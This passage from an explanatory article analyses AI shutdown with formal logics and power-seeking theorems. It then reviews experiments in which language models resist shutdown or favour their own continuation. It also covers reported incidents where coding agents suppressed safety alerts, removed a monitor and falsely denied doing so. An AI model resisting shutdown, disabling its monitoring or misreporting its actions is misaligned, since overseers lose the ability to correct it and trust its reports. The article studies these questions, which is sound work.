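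Nayebi's theorem is also about what an agent will do, whereas an ability formula is about what it could do. In a game structure where the agent from the proof can either idle or take the catastrophic action, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X catastrophe is true, and a model checker can confirm this in one step. Whether the agent will ever take that action depends on a program that may never halt.

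## Does being able to avoid shutdown say whether an agent would?

In version B of the button model, where the sabotage takes effect before the stop signal, the AI can stay on forever whatever the human does, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off is true at *on*. Suppose one AI system in this situation always works, so the human can switch it off at any time, while another disables the button in the first round, so the human can never switch it off. Both systems have the same actions with the same results, so a single game structure describes both, and no ATL formula can be true of one and false of the other.

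### Fixing the policy

The game structure leaves out the policy, the rule by which each system actually chooses. To add it, the modeller deletes all the AI's actions in each state except the one its policy chooses there, and then checks formulas in the reduced model. At *on* in version B, the results are:

| Formula | Full model | AI always works | AI disables at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off | true | false | true |
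| ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off | false | true | false |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬dead | false | true | false |

In a reduced model, the AI has only one action left in each state, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ no longer measures what the AI could do. The informative formulas in such a model are about the human or about all plays.

An ATL strategy fixes an agent's action at every point of a play, so every strategy is a possible policy. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ψ is therefore true in the full model exactly when the agent could have a policy that makes ψ true in every play consistent with that policy. Its truth does not establish whether a particular agent follows such a policy.

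An inspector doesn't always need to know the AI's policy. If ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is true in the full model, it stays true under every AI policy, because removing some of the AI's actions cannot take a winning strategy away from the human. The formula is true at *on* in version A, where an immediate press stops any AI. In version B it is false in the full model, and whether the human can guarantee shutdown depends on the AI's policy.

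Some policies depend on the past. For example, an AI might work for 1,000 rounds and disable the button in round 1,001. The modeller can represent this by adding a round counter to the state. The human can stop this AI in any of the first 1,000 rounds but not afterwards. Someone who watches only those 1,000 rounds cannot distinguish it from an AI that always works.

Other policies involve chance. If an AI in version B disables the button with probability 0.01 in each round, a human who presses the button in the first round stops the AI with probability 0.99. A human who first presses it in the hundredth round succeeds with probability about 0.37, because the AI must have chosen to work in all hundred rounds.

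*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* uses the same method for agents in MDPs. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. In the paper, an agent may have actions that would let it evade shutdown but that its policy doesn't select. The paper also applies the method to language models, where the actions are the pieces of text the model can output, the states include numerical representations of its possible inputs, and the policy is the model itself.

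A policy that behaves well in testing may behave differently in use, and the paper proves limits on how much can change. Suppose that in one environment every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. If such a state exists, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can make a safe agent unsafe. For language models, the paper bounds how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change slightly. These results help most when testing closely resembles actual use.

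### What a false ability formula guarantees

In version A, where the stop signal takes effect first, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F dead is false at *on*. This means the AI has no policy that guarantees the button will eventually be dead, even among policies that nobody has thought of or tested. No test of the AI's behavior could establish this.

But the AI may still disable the button if the human waits. The false formula means only that the human could have prevented this.

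To exclude the outcome altogether, the operators need the stronger formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬dead. Version A would satisfy it if the engineers changed the design so that the AI's attempt to disable the button had no effect. The formula may be too strong, for example if technicians must be able to take the button apart for maintenance. If the model records each agent's last action, the operators can instead require

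⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬(dead ∧ did_disable),

which excludes only a button that the AI has just disabled.

These formulas hold for every policy, so they are the safest kind of requirement. They are also the hardest to meet, because the system must have no action that could contribute to the outcome. An AI agent that edits its operators' software usually has such actions, so the operators also need to know what it would do.

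### Logics of doing and of rational play

Wang notes that the logic of agency centres on the difference between what an agent can do and what it does. The best-known such logics are the logics of *seeing to it that*, or STIT. In STIT, a formula is true or false at a moment on a particular *history*, which is a complete course of events, including the agents' actual choices. An agent sees to it that φ if its actual choice guarantees φ whatever the other agents choose. Many versions also require that φ was not already inevitable. An agent is able to see to it that φ if it does so on at least one of the histories possible at that moment.

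Suppose that in version B the AI works and the human waits. The AI then does not see to it that the button is dead at the next step, although it could have. STIT can express both facts about the same moment, while ATL can express only the AI's ability.

If the AI in version A disables the button while the human waits, then in STIT the two have together seen to it that the button is dead. The AI has not seen to it alone, because the same choice would have led to *off* if the human had pressed the button. An investigator assigning responsibility for the sabotage may find this too lenient to the AI, and would need a further notion, such as an attempt. STIT doesn't predict conduct either, because the modeller has to supply the history.

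*Rational verification* derives conduct from goals. The modeller gives each agent a goal, written as a temporal formula, and asks what happens when the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could achieve its goal by changing only its own strategy if it is now failing. A formula may hold in every equilibrium, in some or in none. In version B, the answer depends on the goals:

| AI's goal | Human's goal | Does the AI disable the button? |
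|---|---|---|
| never be off | switch the AI off | in every equilibrium |
| never be off | keep the AI running with a working button | in some equilibria |
| never have a dead button | any goal | in no equilibrium |

When the human wants to switch the AI off, an AI that wants to stay on has to disable the button in the first round, since otherwise the human could press it. If the human wants the AI running, the AI achieves its goal in one equilibrium by always working while the human waits. In another, the AI disables the button, because it still gets what it wants and the human cannot prevent this. An AI that wants the button to work can guarantee this by never disabling it, so the button keeps working in every equilibrium.

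The game structure is the same and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off is true in all three rows. Rational verification is therefore a better guide to what an agent would do, but it requires knowing the agents' goals. Even with those goals known, it gives no definite prediction in the second row.

### Useful power and pursued power

The power theorems don't require knowledge of the agent's goal. In their sense, an agent "would" keep its options open if doing so is optimal for most permutations of its reward function.

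Thorstad argues that even if power helps with many goals, it doesn't follow that many agents will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* makes the same point about self-preservation, which may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting human preferences. Predicting whether an agent will try to preserve itself therefore requires assumptions about all of its goals and their weights. Thorstad adds that arguments for existential risk need the stronger claim that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

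The objection applies to permutations because a permuted reward function belongs to a different agent. Thorstad considers reading the theorems more charitably, as claims about nearby possible agents. On this reading, an agent that wants to shut down is lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the many permutations that favour staying on. But the theorems contain no model of training, so they can't show which permutations are nearby. Thorstad thinks that even imperfect training could reliably teach a capable agent that shutting down is better than disempowering people.

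Defenders' best reply is to add training to the model, as Krakovna and Kramar did. Nearby agents are then those whose reward functions fit the training data equally well. At least n/(n + 1) of these functions favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of states the agent could visit repeatedly instead of shutting down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that it is implausible that all these reward functions are equally likely, because agents learn features that carry over to new situations. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. If the reward functions were equally likely, an agent that came across a new kind of snake would be no more likely to walk away than to steal it.

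Suppose that training makes each reward function that favours shutdown w times as likely as each of its n counterparts. The lower bound then becomes n/(n + w). For n = 9, it is 90% if w = 1, 50% if w = 9 and 10% if w = 81. The reply is still an argument about a risk, but its strength depends on w, which nobody can derive from the structure of the environment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, which would be a reason to expect a smaller w.

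Another approach starts from the agent's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* discusses a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it or make a press less likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one to what it expects after one, and if its preferences and choices meet six conditions. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the effects of doing so.

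The paper replies that a request can change the agent's choice. An agent that receives one may conclude that continuing would be harmful, or may simply prefer not to defy people. Experiments can test whether requests have this effect.

### Experiments with language models

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a simple grid world in which an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones the end of the game from step 2 to step 5. Agents with ordinary training often learn to press it because they can then collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer games, and these agents choose between the two lengths at random. Both kinds of agent have the same available moves, so an ability formula about prolonging the game has the same truth value for both. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* criticizes the second kind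 for giving up coins, a loss that grows without limit as the longer game offers more of them.

In the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance that the paper discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

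An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

The instructions did not remove any of the models' actions, so an ability formula about avoiding shutdown would have been true in every condition where the models could avoid it. Yet how often they resisted ranged from almost always to almost never.

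Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 runs for each condition:

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| that it might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| that complying takes priority over the task | 100% |
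| also that shutdown would mean wiping the model and replacing it with a newer one | 100% |

These figures are not comparable with Schlatter's, because the DeepMind team counted any delay as non-compliance, even if the model only looked around first or tried to submit its answers early. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. All three models always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the task.

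The team concludes that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. The models had two conflicting instructions and no clear indication of which took priority. Gemini's reasoning also suggests that it sometimes treated the shutdown message as part of the puzzle. This possibility came up in its reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of the non-compliant runs with a warning, which were fewer.

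One commenter on the post disagrees, arguing that the models recognised that shutdown would stop them from finishing and acted on that, which is the reasoning instrumental convergence predicts. The commenter also argues that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning, and that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might help with a task. A second commenter distinguishes avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and finds no evidence here for the general tendency.

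The results fit both explanations. They count against a self-preservation motive strong enough to override clear instructions in this setting, but they don't rule out a weak one. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested recommendations instead of actions. They asked 23 models to decide whether a new AI system should replace an old one, given both systems' scores on standard tests. Each model judged the same case twice, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. The researchers counted how often it recommended keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second. Over 1,000 cases, the rates for some of the models were:

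| Model | Rate of self-serving reversals |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |

Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Reversals were most common when the new system was only slightly better. More reasoning reduced them. The reversal rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% at its low reasoning setting to 37.9% at its high one.

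Every model could give either recommendation, so the models differed only in what they did. But the measure may not isolate self-preservation, because role-playing is a serious rival explanation. A model that argues for whichever side it has been assigned would score 100%, even though the new system is not yet running and has nothing to preserve.

The study does expose a weakness in some of the opposing evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. Migliarini and colleagues warn that safety training can teach models to deny dangerous motives that still affect their decisions.

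*Survive at All Costs* (2026) favours self-preservation as an explanation. In one case study, the researchers observed how a language model managing a company's financial files behaved under threat of shutdown. They relate its misbehaviour to a self-preservation trait, and report that they could influence it by adjusting a *persona vector*, a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. This is more direct than inferring a motive from behaviour, but changing a trait might also affect how the model follows instructions or plays a role.

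*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies and rates the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. The review gives none of the studies a high rating for how well their results carry over to actual use. It covers models available up to mid-2025, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues warn that their findings don't limit what more capable models might do. They add that realistic tests of the most dangerous behaviour may be impossible to carry out responsibly.

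### Two incidents at OpenAI

Evidence from actual use is also hard to interpret. On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its AI agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during coding work. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol suppressed security alerts on October 3 after deciding that an instruction not to send Slack messages covered them. On October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor while copying existing code and later wrongly denied doing so.

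Neither agent was resisting shutdown. But operators who lose their monitoring can no longer ensure that they intervene when, and only when, an agent misbehaves, even if the stop button still works.

In the first incident, the agent's conduct changed while its options stayed the same. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that the agent first concluded that the rule about messages didn't apply to safety alerts, then reversed its decision. At both points, it could have suppressed the alerts or left them on. Neither incident received OpenAI's highest severity rating, and neither run stopped automatically.

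OpenAI has since updated an automatic reviewer to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. If the block works, it changes what agents can do, so it should protect the monitor whatever their motives. An instruction to leave the monitor alone would only change how likely they are to disable it.

OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for why its agents disabled their own monitors. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company is considering whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence.

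OpenAI plans to find out by examining the models' internal activity, comparing their behaviour in paired tests, and restarting agents repeatedly from the same point to see how they continue, according to Help Net Security. Restarting an agent repeatedly estimates its policy in a single state, where its available actions are the same each time. The paired tests could help to separate the explanations. If agents remove a monitor more readily than other software that is equally in their way, that would point to evasion, but overzealous instruction-following would be the better explanation if they remove both equally often.
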